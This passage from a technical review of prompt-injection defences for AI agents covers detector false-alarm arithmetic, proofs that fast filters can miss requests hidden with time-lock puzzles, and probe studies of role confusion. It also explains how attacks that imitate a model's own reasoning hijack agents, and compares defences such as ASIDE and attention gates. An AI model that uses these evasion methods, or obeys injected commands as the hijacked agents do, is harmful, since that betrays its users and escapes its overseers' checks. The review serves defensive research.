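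PIPETTE remains weakest against persistent attackers. On the 40 hard cases, two search methods rewrote each injection up to about 250 times. The more successful method still hijacked GPT-OSS-20B in 10% of cases after PIPETTE training, down from 92.5%, and Qwen3.6-27B in 5%, down from 70%. The search methods used a small, 4-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model or a larger budget might do better. PIPETTE also searches for attacks only once, before retraining, so it can't find weaknesses that retraining creates.

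### How often an alarm is right

Benchmarks contain far more attacks than ordinary use, which makes detectors look more practical than they are. Suppose one page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile pages and flags 1% of clean ones. In a million pages, it flags 99 of the 100 hostile pages and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged page is hostile is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098,

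or about one in 100. Catching every hostile page would hardly change this. Reducing false alarms to 0.01% would make about half of the flags correct, so the false-alarm rate has to be roughly as low as the share of hostile pages. At the rate of eight pages in a million from Khodayari and colleagues' count, only about one flag in 1,300 would be correct with the original detector.

Current tests are too small to establish such low rates. DataSentinel's test produced one false alarm in 700 clean texts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 clean texts with no false alarms.

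False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 clean observations per task and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 18% of its tasks will contain at least one false alarm. A model trained to ignore injections avoids this problem because it doesn't raise alarms, but its mistakes on clean text leave tasks unfinished.

If an agent reads 200 pages a day, the detector in the example would flag two clean pages a day and one hostile page about every 50 days. If the software blocks flagged pages automatically, the agent misses 1% of the pages it would otherwise read. This may be acceptable for web research, where another page often has the same facts, but not if the flagged text is the email that the user wants answered.

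Asking the user about each flag preserves the text but produces about 100 needless questions for each useful one. Someone who has approved the first 100 will probably approve the next without reading it, and the detector's 99% catch rate will then provide little protection. The agent therefore needs to ask about only a small fraction of what the detector flags.

One way to achieve this is to ask the user only when the agent has read a flagged text and is about to do something risky, such as sending money or data. If one clean page in 50 leads to such an action, the 9,999 false alarms in a million pages produce about 200 questions. If every detected attack also leads to one, there are another 99 questions, so about one question in three is justified. The user would be asked roughly every 17 days. This works for an agent that mostly reads, but a refund assistant considers a payment after almost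 every message, so nearly every false alarm would still lead to a question.

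## The case that filters in front of a model cannot be complete

The detectors in the last section all let some attacks through. Two groups of researchers have proved limits on how far developers can fix such weaknesses in filters that stand between incoming text and the model. One group studied filters that use far less computing power than the model, and the other studied filters that rewrite dangerous text into safe text.

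### Puzzles that take a set time to solve

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. Such a puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a known number of steps that must be done one after another, so it can't be solved before a certain amount of time has passed.

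The maker picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product n and a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone can find it by squaring r, taking the remainder, and repeating this t times. The maker knows p and q, so he can first replace the huge exponent 2^t by its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n is 77. Squaring repeatedly gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 directly. When the primes have hundreds of digits and t is in the billions, the maker's method is still fast, but everyone else has to do billions of squarings in a row.

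Cryptographers have relied for decades on the assumption that outsiders have no shortcut, but nobody has proved it. Anyone who can factor n gets the maker's shortcut, and a large enough quantum computer could factor it. Newer puzzles rest on a problem that may be hard even for quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues proved their theorem only for the 1996 design.

### Hiding a request in ordinary text

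A language model uses random numbers to choose each word it writes. Ball and colleagues represent honest users with a language model, G, that writes innocent prompts and that everyone knows, including the filter's designer. The attacker's version, G′, writes prompts in the same way but replaces the random numbers with a puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random numbers to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, so the resulting text looks like an innocent prompt.

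The proof also builds a model M′ that reverses the process. M′ works out which numbers produced the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If it finds no request, it answers as the original model M would.

A single word may not reveal the random bits used to choose it. Suppose G should write a certain word a quarter of the time, and does so when two random bits are both 0. If the text has a different word, the bits could have been any of the other three combinations. Ball and colleagues' generator carries this remaining uncertainty into its choice of the next word, so a long enough text reveals all the bits.

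The theorem shows that a suitable G′ and M′ exist for any model M that takes about t steps per token and any G whose prompts vary enough. M′ answers a disguised request almost exactly as M answers the plain one, and it behaves like M on nearly all innocent prompts. A filter that runs for far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, can hardly distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G.

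This limit differs from the one based on total variation distance (TV). A detector with unlimited time could solve the puzzle in every hostile prompt, and innocent prompts almost never contain a harmful request, so the TV between the two kinds of prompt is close to 1. The bound 1 − TV would therefore allow an almost perfect detector, but a fast filter can't come near that. If a filter's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most one percentage point, and it flags 5% of innocent prompts, it catches at most 6% of hostile ones.

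### How much weaker the filter has to be

The theorem applies only when the filter has much less computing power than the model. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than a million steps, but not a filter half as powerful as the model. The theorem also doesn't give a value for ε, so nobody can use it to calculate how large a guard model a company needs.

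In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the later conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) argue that real guards are much weaker than the models they protect, because a very large guard would add cost and delay. Their example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters. Prompt Guard 2, from the last section, has only 86 million.

Running many small filters in parallel can't close the gap. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, explains that solving the puzzle takes a number of successive steps that parallel work can't reduce. A filter that can take as many successive steps as M′ can solve the puzzle too.

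Ball and colleagues argue against using a filter as capable as the model because the company could use it in place of the model, and because someone would have to make sure that the filter itself is safe. Both reasons assume that the company distrusts the model. In prompt injection, the company usually trusts the model and distrusts the text, so a second copy of the model can be a useful guard. The MELON defence already does this by running the agent again without the user's task. If the agent were M′, the second run would also open the puzzle and propose the attacker's tool call, which is the sign MELON uses to detect an injection.

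### The model in the proof

Nobody would knowingly deploy M′. In the formal proof, it checks whatever it decrypts against a built-in set of harmful requests, and the hidden request has to be very short. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the theorem provides a malicious replacement for every honest model, which doesn't mean that an attacker can break any given model already in use. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the proof in concluding that the result should hold for any system based on filters.

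Ball and colleagues reply that a filter designed without access to a model's internals has to work for every model, so one model for which it fails is enough to refute it. This is a good answer to a vendor who promises that a filter will protect any model, but a weaker objection to a company that claims only that one filter worked in tests with one model.

They also point out that weaknesses that look artificial sometimes turn out to be real. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical edge case. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't make M′ any more likely to exist.

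Experiments provide more direct evidence. Quanta Magazine describes an October 2025 demonstration in which researchers put forbidden requests into a simple code that large models could decode but their filters could not. The requests got past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Ball and colleagues tried several codes on two small guard models. One guard let through 34% of the plain requests and 66% to 88% of the coded ones. The other already let through 79% of the plain requests, so the codes made less difference.

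These results confirm that attackers can exploit a gap in ability between a filter and a model. However, coded text looks strange, and a filter could block it by rejecting anything it can't interpret. The text in the proof would pass such a filter because it looks ordinary, but it works only on a model built to decode it. The experiments don't show whether any real model behaves like M′.

Ball and colleagues prove stronger versions of this result for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, ordinary encryption can replace the puzzle, and no practical filter can detect the hidden request, even if it has more computing power than the model. Someone would have to build the key into the model, so this matters most to a company that gets its model from a supplier it doesn't trust. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to the model's internals,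 where they might find the key, since a filter that only processes text can't.

### From user prompts to web pages

In the theorem, the attacker is a user prompting a model for harmful output, whereas an injection attacker writes a page or email that somebody else's agent will read. The proof doesn't depend on who supplies the text, so much of it carries over to injection if G writes honest web pages, the hidden request is a command to the agent, and M′ can pick out the page from the rest of its context.

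The text must also be long enough to hold the puzzle. If n has 2,048 bits, r and the disguised form of n together need about 4,000 random bits. At roughly five random bits per word, these two numbers take up at least 800 words, not counting the other parts. An attacker could fit this into a web page but not into a short refund request.

The refund fraudster doesn't need a puzzle, because his message hides nothing. The message is dangerous because it relies on an approval that the agent can't check. A later section covers Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's separate argument about this problem.

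### Filters on what the model produces

A filter can also inspect the model's output, which gives it more information. Ball and colleagues prove a companion theorem for such filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model M whose outputs vary enough, they construct a model M′ and a measure of harm such that the outputs of M′ are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from harmless outputs of M.

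The proof hides a puzzle in the output instead of the prompt, and makes it too hard for either the model or the filter to solve. Only the measure of harm, which represents what eventually happens in the world, can solve it. The paper's more realistic example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. A reader might not recognise the harm until the company had carried out the plan.

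Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. This exception matters for agents because many of their outputs are tool calls with a few definite values. Software can compare the account number in a payment with the one on file, and the theorem does not rule out that check. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that writes long advice or code, whose effects may be hard to predict.

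The result about input filters extends to filters that may edit a prompt as well as reject it. The extension uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in generated text. If a watermark survives a class of edits, a hidden request can survive an efficient filter that makes only those edits. Nobody knows how to make a watermark that survives every edit, so a filter that rewrites text heavily may still destroy the request.

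### Rewriting unsafe prompts

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a limit on rewriting without any assumption about computing power. Let X be the set of possible prompts, f(x) the risk of prompt x, and τ the threshold below which a prompt counts as safe. A defence D replaces each prompt x with D(x) before the model reads it. Bhatt and colleagues consider three properties:

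- Continuity: a small enough change in x makes only a small change in D(x).
- Preservation of utility: D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

They prove that no defence can have all three if risk also varies continuously, some prompts are safe and others unsafe, and X is connected, which means that it is all in one piece. (X must also meet a mild technical condition that lets nearby points be told apart.)

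The simplest case is the interval from 0 to 1 with risk f(x) = x and a threshold of 0.5. The defence D has to leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, so D(x) approaches 0.5 as x approaches 0.5 from below. Since D is continuous, D(0.5) = 0.5. The risk there is 0.5, which isn't below the threshold, so the defence is incomplete.

The general proof follows the same steps. A continuous defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave the limits of safe prompts unchanged. In a connected space that contains both safe and unsafe prompts, at least one of these limits lies exactly at the threshold.

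The failure in the basic version can be as small as one prompt. Suppose the defence leaves x unchanged up to 0.5 and replaces every larger x with 1 − x, so 0.7 becomes 0.3 and 1 becomes 0. This defence is continuous, preserves every safe prompt, and brings every prompt except 0.5 below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt at the threshold may do no harm. If real damage begins at a risk of 0.6 and the defender sets the threshold at 0.5, the remaining prompt does no damage.

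### Relaxed and stronger versions

Bhatt and colleagues say that the impossibility still holds if the defence may change a safe prompt's risk by up to ε. But they prove only that some prompt at the threshold keeps a risk of at least τ − ε, which can still be safe. With ε = 0.1, the defence D(x) = min(x, 0.4) is continuous and changes the risk of safe prompts by less than 0.1. No prompt ends up with a risk above 0.4, so the defence is complete. In this example, allowing small changes to safe prompts is enough to avoid the trilemma.

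Their next result limits how safe the defence can make prompts near the threshold. Suppose risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the defence increases the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K. If z is the fixed point at the threshold, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · distance(x, z).

With L = K = 1, the defence can't bring a prompt at 0.6 below 0.4, and replacing x with 1 − x brings it to exactly 0.4. The inequality limits the safety margin, but every prompt except the one at 0.5 can still be safe.

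In the strongest version, some prompts remain unsafe after the defence acts on them. The defence moves a prompt x at distance δ from z by at most (K + 1)δ, because it leaves z fixed and puts D(x) within Kδ of z. If it lowers risk by at most ℓ per unit moved, it can remove at most ℓ(K + 1)δ of risk from x. If the risk of x exceeds the threshold by more than this, x stays unsafe, and so do all prompts close enough to it.

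For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimate that risk rises by about 5 per unit of distance where it crosses the threshold most steeply, and they assume a defence with ℓ = 1 and K = 1. At a distance of 0.1 from that crossing, the risk is then 0.5 above the threshold. The defence can remove at most 0.2, which leaves 0.3. But ℓ depends on the defence as well as the model. A defence that moves prompts in a direction where risk falls quickly has a larger ℓ, and the theorem may not apply to it.

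### What the computer checked and what the tests found

Bhatt and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Their files contain about 360 theorems and no unproved steps. The conclusions therefore follow from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether real prompts and defences satisfy those assumptions.

They also mapped the risk of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and the other for how much authority it invoked. The prompts were therefore harmful requests from users, not injections in web pages. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated what would happen if a defence moved each unsafe prompt to another cell.

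A smooth defence left 68 cells unsafe on the measure used, including all three that the strongest theorem predicted would stay unsafe. This defence was designed to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk fell fastest, so it was barely aimed at making them safer. Defences that jumped between cells left fewer unsafe: 55 with jumps of up to one step, 29 with up to three steps, 3 with up to five steps, and none with up to eight steps.

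The jumping defences are not continuous, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem, but it does show how much the theorem depends on assuming continuity. The researchers moved points on a recorded map, though, and a program that rewrites real text might not find a safe version with the same meaning.

### Text comes in separate pieces

Real prompts are finite strings of tokens, with no gradual path from one to the next. Bhatt and colleagues answer that measured risks at a finite number of prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, where their theorem applies. But the extra points need not correspond to any text. In the interval example, suppose the only real prompts are 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. Replacing each x above 0.5 with 1 − x makes all of them safe, and the defence fails at 0.5, which is not a real prompt.

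The theorem also does not cover filters that reject text. Prompt Guard 2, for example, changes abruptly at its threshold, passing a text that scores just below it and discarding one that scores just above. Bhatt and colleagues mention classifiers among the defences that motivate their work, but they exclude hard classifiers from its scope, along with output filters, human review and changes to the model's training. These exclusions cover most of the defences in the last section. The next section discusses whether training can teach a model to keep a stranger's text apart from its instructions.

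Their discrete version avoids the objection about gradual paths. It assumes that there are finitely many prompts, some of them unsafe, and that D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. If D is complete, it has to map some different prompts to the same result. For any unsafe prompt u, completeness makes D(u) safe, so D(D(u)) = D(u). The two different prompts u and D(u) therefore produce the same result. By the same argument, if D keeps all prompts distinct, it can't make any unsafe prompt safe.

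If three of ten possible prompts are unsafe, a complete defence can produce at most seven different texts. The agent can't tell from the filtered text whether the original prompt was an attack or the same harmless text. A company that wants to investigate attacks therefore has to store the original prompt before the filter changes it.

This loss is often acceptable. If a filter deletes an injected command from a customer's email, the result may be identical to the email without the command, which is what the defender wants. The loss matters when the filter also removes facts the agent needs, as Prompt Guard 2 can.

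Every version of the trilemma assumes that a text's risk depends only on the text itself. This is false for the refund message, so a defence that has access only to the message can't determine whether to leave it unchanged.

### What each theorem assumes and leaves open

| Theorem | Assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters, Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist, honest prompts vary enough, and the model may be malicious | A filter much faster than the model that works for every model | Any particular honest model, and filters that match the model's computing power or read its internals |
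| Output filters, Ball and colleagues | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm can be too hard for the filter to judge | An efficient filter that catches every kind of harm from every model | Checks for harm that is easy to recognise, such as a payment to the wrong account |
| Continuous trilemma, Bhatt and colleagues | Prompts form a connected space, and risk and rewriting are continuous | Leaving safe prompts unchanged while bringing every prompt below the threshold | Rejection, abrupt rewriting, small changes to safe prompts, and training |
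| Discrete trilemma, Bhatt and colleagues | There are finitely many prompts, some unsafe, and safe ones stay unchanged | Making every prompt safe while keeping all prompts distinct | Complete defences that merge prompts |

None of the four results applies to MELON, because it has as much computing power as the agent, checks tool calls, and stops the agent instead of rewriting text. It still missed attacks that changed only what the agent told the user. A defence that these theorems do not cover can therefore be incomplete for other reasons, and only tests can show how often it fails.

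## The case that models do not reliably track who is speaking

The filters in the last section judge text before it reaches the model. An agent would depend on them less if its model kept track of where each piece of text came from and did not follow instructions in a stranger's email. The surrounding software usually knows the source of each text and passes it to the model as a tag. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that inside the model, a text's style often matters more than its tag.

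### Role tags and the authority they carry

A role tag is a marker that the software places around text to show its part in the conversation. Current models typically have separate tags for the developer's system prompt, the user's messages, the model's replies and tool results. Models that reason in writing before they answer also have a tag for that reasoning.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces role tags to a formatting trick. An early language model given a question might continue with another question, because it had only learned to continue text. Users got answers by writing the prompt as a dialogue with a label for each speaker. Developers later replaced these typed labels with special markers that the software inserts, and trained models to treat each role differently.

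The tags now also indicate authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks tool results, which the model should use as information but not obey. The model's own reasoning is meant to settle what to do next, and the model normally acts on its conclusions without questioning them again. In the refund example, the email arrives inside a tool result, so the model should not obey any instructions in it.

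A model may refuse an injected command because it represents the command as part of a tool result, in which case the wording shouldn't matter. It may also refuse because it learned during training that such commands are typical of attacks, so a command with unfamiliar wording may succeed. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks, even after training on the instruction hierarchy.

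### Measuring the role that a model assigns to text

A refusal looks the same whatever its reason, so Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal computations. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from these numbers.

A probe trained on ordinary conversations would learn the wrong thing, because text inside user tags also sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text and put each one inside each of five tags, for the system prompt, the user, the model's reasoning, its reply and a tool result. This gave 1,250 examples per model. The words were identical across the five versions, so the probe could learn only what the tags do to the hidden state. For a token t with hidden state hₜ, the probe then gives a probability

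P(role | hₜ)

for each role. The user score of a passage is the average probability of "user" over its tokens, and its reasoning score is the average probability of "reasoning".

They applied the probe for GPT-OSS-20B to a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the replies 5%. The model's reasoning still scored 83% after they removed every tag. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

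This was one conversation and one model. A broader test used four open models and the user's messages from 200 conversations. It compared putting those messages in the correct tags with putting them in tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear.

| Model | User score, user tags | User score, tool tags | Tool score, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
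| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags raised the tool score, which had been at most about 5% under user tags, but user-style text still scored mostly as user text in all four models.

Position can override tags too. In GPT-OSS-20B, untagged text at the very start of the input scored close to 100% as system prompt, and the score fell steadily as the text moved further from the start. A correctly tagged system prompt that began at the hundredth token scored only about 5%.

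These scores show that style and tags have overlapping effects inside the model, but they do not show that the model has lost the tag. The probe measures movement along the directions in which tags shift the hidden state of neutral text. Style may push the state in the same directions while a record of the true tag remains elsewhere in it, where a differently trained probe could find it.

### From the measured role to the agent's actions

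The scores matter more if they predict what an agent does. Ye and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B summarise web pages that contained a command to send a secret file to an outside address. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which stated whose text it was. They then grouped 1,000 attempts by the command's user score. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

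In a regression that held the claimed role constant, each rise of ten percentage points in the user score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, which suggests that the score predicts success beyond the effect of the claimed role. The control was needed because framings that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score, so those claims alone might have explained the higher success. The result rests on one model, one command and one kind of task, and an unmeasured feature of the framings could drive both the score and the success.

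A second experiment varied the style of the attack. Attacks that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning succeeded in 61% of attempts on average across six OpenAI models. When another language model rewrote each imitation in ordinary prose with the same argument, the success rate fell to 10%. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average reasoning score of the imitations fell from 79% to 29%. Another test on that model changed one feature at a time, and altering only the sentence structure cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 26%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the content of the argument mattered little.

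These were direct attacks, in which a user typed the harmful request. But the imitation also worked when it was placed in a web page that an agent was reading, succeeding in 56% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model. Ordinary injected commands succeeded in at most 2% of attempts, except against GPT-OSS-20B, where they reached 26%.

The theory has trouble explaining the low success rate of ordinary injections. They read like user messages, so they should have worked if style alone decided how much authority a model gives a text. Ye and colleagues reply that the models had memorised this familiar kind of attack. That fits the results, but so does the possibility that a model keeps some record of the tag and uses it part of the time. A test with harmless, unfamiliar commands in tool results could help separate the two explanations, because a model would not have learned to treat them as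 suspicious.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, reports the researchers' prediction that defence will remain a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve genuine role perception. The evidence comes from open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies that build the strongest closed models can run the same probes on them.

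### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether a model of the standard design could ever track sources perfectly. Let Z be a token's internal representation and let R record whether the token came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error in recovering R from Z is

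½ · [1 − TV(P(Z | trusted), P(Z | untrusted))].

This is the earlier limit on detectors, halved because the overall error is the average of the false-alarm and miss rates. The total variation distance (TV) now compares the internal representations of trusted and untrusted text instead of honest and attacked messages. If TV is 0.98, even the best classifier gets 1% of tokens wrong. The error reaches zero only if the two sets of representations never overlap.

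Pant and colleagues build on this formula to argue that no defence inside such a model can guarantee what they call semantic-faithful control. A model has this property if rewording a stranger's text without changing its meaning never changes the probability that the model refuses, calls a tool or writes to memory.

Pant and colleagues start from the overlap between the representations of system prompts and user messages. A standard model gives each token the same starting vector, or embedding, wherever the token came from. Between 62% and 82% of the vocabulary in a large collection of system prompts also appeared in user messages, so the representations certainly overlap at the model's input. In deeper layers, however, a token's hidden state also reflects the text around it, including any tags, and Pant and colleagues simply assume that some overlap remains.

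They did measure the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but with maximum mean discrepancy, a different distance. This distance can be small for two distributions that are close together but do not overlap. Their value of 0.76 in the last layer they examined is therefore compatible with a total variation distance of 1, at which the two distributions can be told apart without error.

Untrusted text must reach the computation that chooses the agent's actions. In a standard model, it does so through attention, which forms weighted averages of information from earlier tokens. An assistant that gave no weight to an email couldn't answer it. But the text can influence a decision without giving its sender control over it. For example, a date in a stranger's email may determine which travel record the assistant looks up without being able to trigger a payment.

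The final part of the proof concerns training. A message can be worded in endlessly many ways, and training covers only a finite number of them, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. The proof then concludes that the property fails for some untested wording, which doesn't follow. A program that has added a thousand pairs of numbers correctly may be correct for every pair, even though the thousand tests don't prove it. A model that refused everything would also have the property, though it would be useless. The theorem therefore limits what training examples can guarantee, but a trained model may still have the property.

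A labelling error also does not always lead to a successful attack. The 1% of labels that are wrong might fall on unimportant words in harmless sentences, and a command that the model attributes to the user may still look too suspicious to follow. But an attacker chooses his words, so if he can find the kind of text that the model mislabels, he will cause the error far more often than 1% of the time.

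Semantic-faithful control is an odd target for the refund assistant in any case. An assistant that pays whenever a stranger claims to have approval, however he words the claim, fully satisfies it, while one that refuses one wording 99.9% of the time and an equivalent wording 99.8% of the time does not.

Pant and colleagues exclude three kinds of system from the theorem: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models with a fixed barrier in their attention, and systems in which software outside the model authorises each action. One possible reply to both papers is therefore that developers can build the distinction between sources into the model itself.

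### Marking every token with its source

A role tag marks only the beginning and end of a passage, and the model has to carry that information to all the tokens in between. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks each token instead. The software labels every token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, splitting each embedding into pairs of numbers and turning each pair (x, y) into (−y, x). The word "pay" then has one vector in the user's request and a different one in an email. An attacker can't forge the label by typing, because the label isn't part of the text.

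An older method, instructional segment embeddings (ISE), adds a learned vector to each token according to its role. Zverev and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary models that had special markers and a prompt explaining which part of the input was data. They trained all three versions of each of six models on the same everyday tasks, with no examples of attacks.

The main measure is a separation score, which is high if a model carries out an unrelated instruction when it is in the instruction part of the input but not when it is in the data part. ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the ordinary versions of the models, with little change in usefulness. The table gives average attack success rates for the six models on four tests of indirect injection.

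| Test | Ordinary model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar attacks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar attacks | 45% | 36% |

ISE improved none of these averages by more than about two points. ASIDE did not help every model, and on the unfamiliar attacks Llama 2 7B became slightly easier to hijack. But an intervention suggests that the rotation caused the average improvement. When the researchers left the injected words unrotated in an ASIDE model, as if they were instructions, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often.

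Probe results suggest why ISE did worse. With both methods, a probe could perfectly separate instruction tokens from data tokens at the model's input. ASIDE kept nearly all of this separation in later layers, while ISE fell to about the level of an ordinary model. In ordinary models, the two kinds of token also became fairly separable after several layers. This is evidence against a large overlap in those layers, although no finite set of examples can show that the overlap is zero.

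ASIDE's advantage over ISE may depend on the model and the attack. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that ISE beats ASIDE on direct injection for Qwen3, and that absolute figures are hard to compare because ASIDE starts from models without instruction training. It also lists AIR, a method that adds the source marker again at every layer so that later layers don't have to preserve it.

Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. That seems generous, because ASIDE only guarantees that instructions and data have different embeddings at the input. The later layers process both together, and nothing forces them to keep the two apart. ASIDE's tests also used single exchanges without tools, and no attacker adapted to the defence.

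### Restricting attention to untrusted text

Other designs act on attention, the route by which a stranger's words reach the model's decisions. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, give every token one of four labels, for the developer, the model itself, the user or permitted data, and untrusted data. They add a learned vector for the label to the token's embedding and a learned bias to attention. If qᵢ and kⱼ are the vectors that determine how strongly token i attends to token j, the attention score becomes

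qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where d is the length of those vectors and B depends only on the two labels, rᵢ and rⱼ. The bias is strongly negative when the model's own text or the user's text attends to untrusted data. A bias of −5, for example, would divide the weight by about 148 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

Without this defence, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the test collection. With it, the success rate was close to zero, and the researchers report that the model also resisted attacks designed with full access to its weights. But the training data make the task easier than it is in real use. Zhang, Huang and Gu inserted injections into passages labelled as permitted data and gave only the injected words the untrusted label, so the label marked exactly where the attack was. The held-out test from the same collection used the same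 labelling. The software around an email assistant can determine only that the whole email came from a stranger. If it labels the whole email as untrusted, the model suppresses the facts it needs along with any command.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer control. A model's attention consists of many units called heads, some of which contribute more than others to following instructions. Each head gets learned gates between 0 and 1, which multiply the weight it gives to trusted and untrusted tokens. Suppose a head would give equal weight to the user's request and a command injected in an email. With gates of 1 for trusted tokens and 0.1 for untrusted ones, the request receives 91% of their combined weight and the command 9%. Another head's gate for untrusted tokens can stay near 1, so the model can still use the facts in the email.

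For Llama-3.3-70B, this adds 46,080 trainable numbers, compared with 349 million for Meta-SecAlign, the preference-training defence from an earlier section. Shilov and colleagues trained their gates on the same kind of examples and compared the two defences. The first row of the table gives the best result from the attack tool RL-Hammer.

| Test of Llama-3.3-70B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | Heads of Security |
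|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer, attack succeeds | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| AgentDojo, fixed attack succeeds | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed without attack | 33.7% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, RL-Hammer succeeded in 97% of cases without a defence, 85% with Meta-SecAlign's training method and 10% with the gates. This is a large gain against an attacker who adapts, but an attack that used the model's weights, and that an AI system had refined specifically against the gates, still succeeded in 50% of cases. That attack needed about three times as much compute as against the undefended model.

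The gates also nearly halved the number of tasks completed on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which outside text can contain instructions that the agent needs. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some legitimate tasks, such as installing a software package, require following such instructions. Their method enforces a boundary that someone else has set, and doesn't decide which instructions the user has authorised.

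Ignoring an injection can make a model less likely to report it. In a test where GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any injection, it flagged 11% of injections without the gates and 3% with them. With only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, it flagged 28%. All versions sent the attacker's email in less than 1% of cases, so the drop in flagging did no direct harm here, but it would matter to a company that wants to know when it is under attack.

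The same paper includes a later test of ASIDE, in which three of ASIDE's developers took part. Every ASIDE version of GPT-OSS-20B largely lost the ability to call tools. These versions completed about 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. The training may have caused this more than the rotation did, because ASIDE retrains the whole model on short exercises that contain no tool calls. Until somebody trains an ASIDE model on agent tasks, ASIDE's good results on single exchanges are weak evidence of how well it would work in agents.

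Shilov and colleagues also applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo. The undefended model often failed to represent tool results as tool results. With the gates, the probes identified tool results much more accurately, and injected text had a lower user score. A change in design can therefore reduce role confusion, at least in this model.

### Role probes as detectors

If a passage arrives in a tool result but the model internally represents it as the user's words, the mismatch might reveal an attack before the agent acts. Ye and colleagues leave this question open. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, by Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI, tests an adapted role probe that measures how much third-party text resembles a system prompt. It compares the probe with four other detectors that use a model's internal state, on 2,000 attacks and 1,000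 benign inputs for each of two models.

The table shows how often three of the detectors scored an attack higher than an honest input, with separate results for attacks the model obeyed and those it did not. A result of 50% is no better than guessing. PIShield uses a probe trained to recognise inputs that contain an injection, and Attention Tracker measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction.

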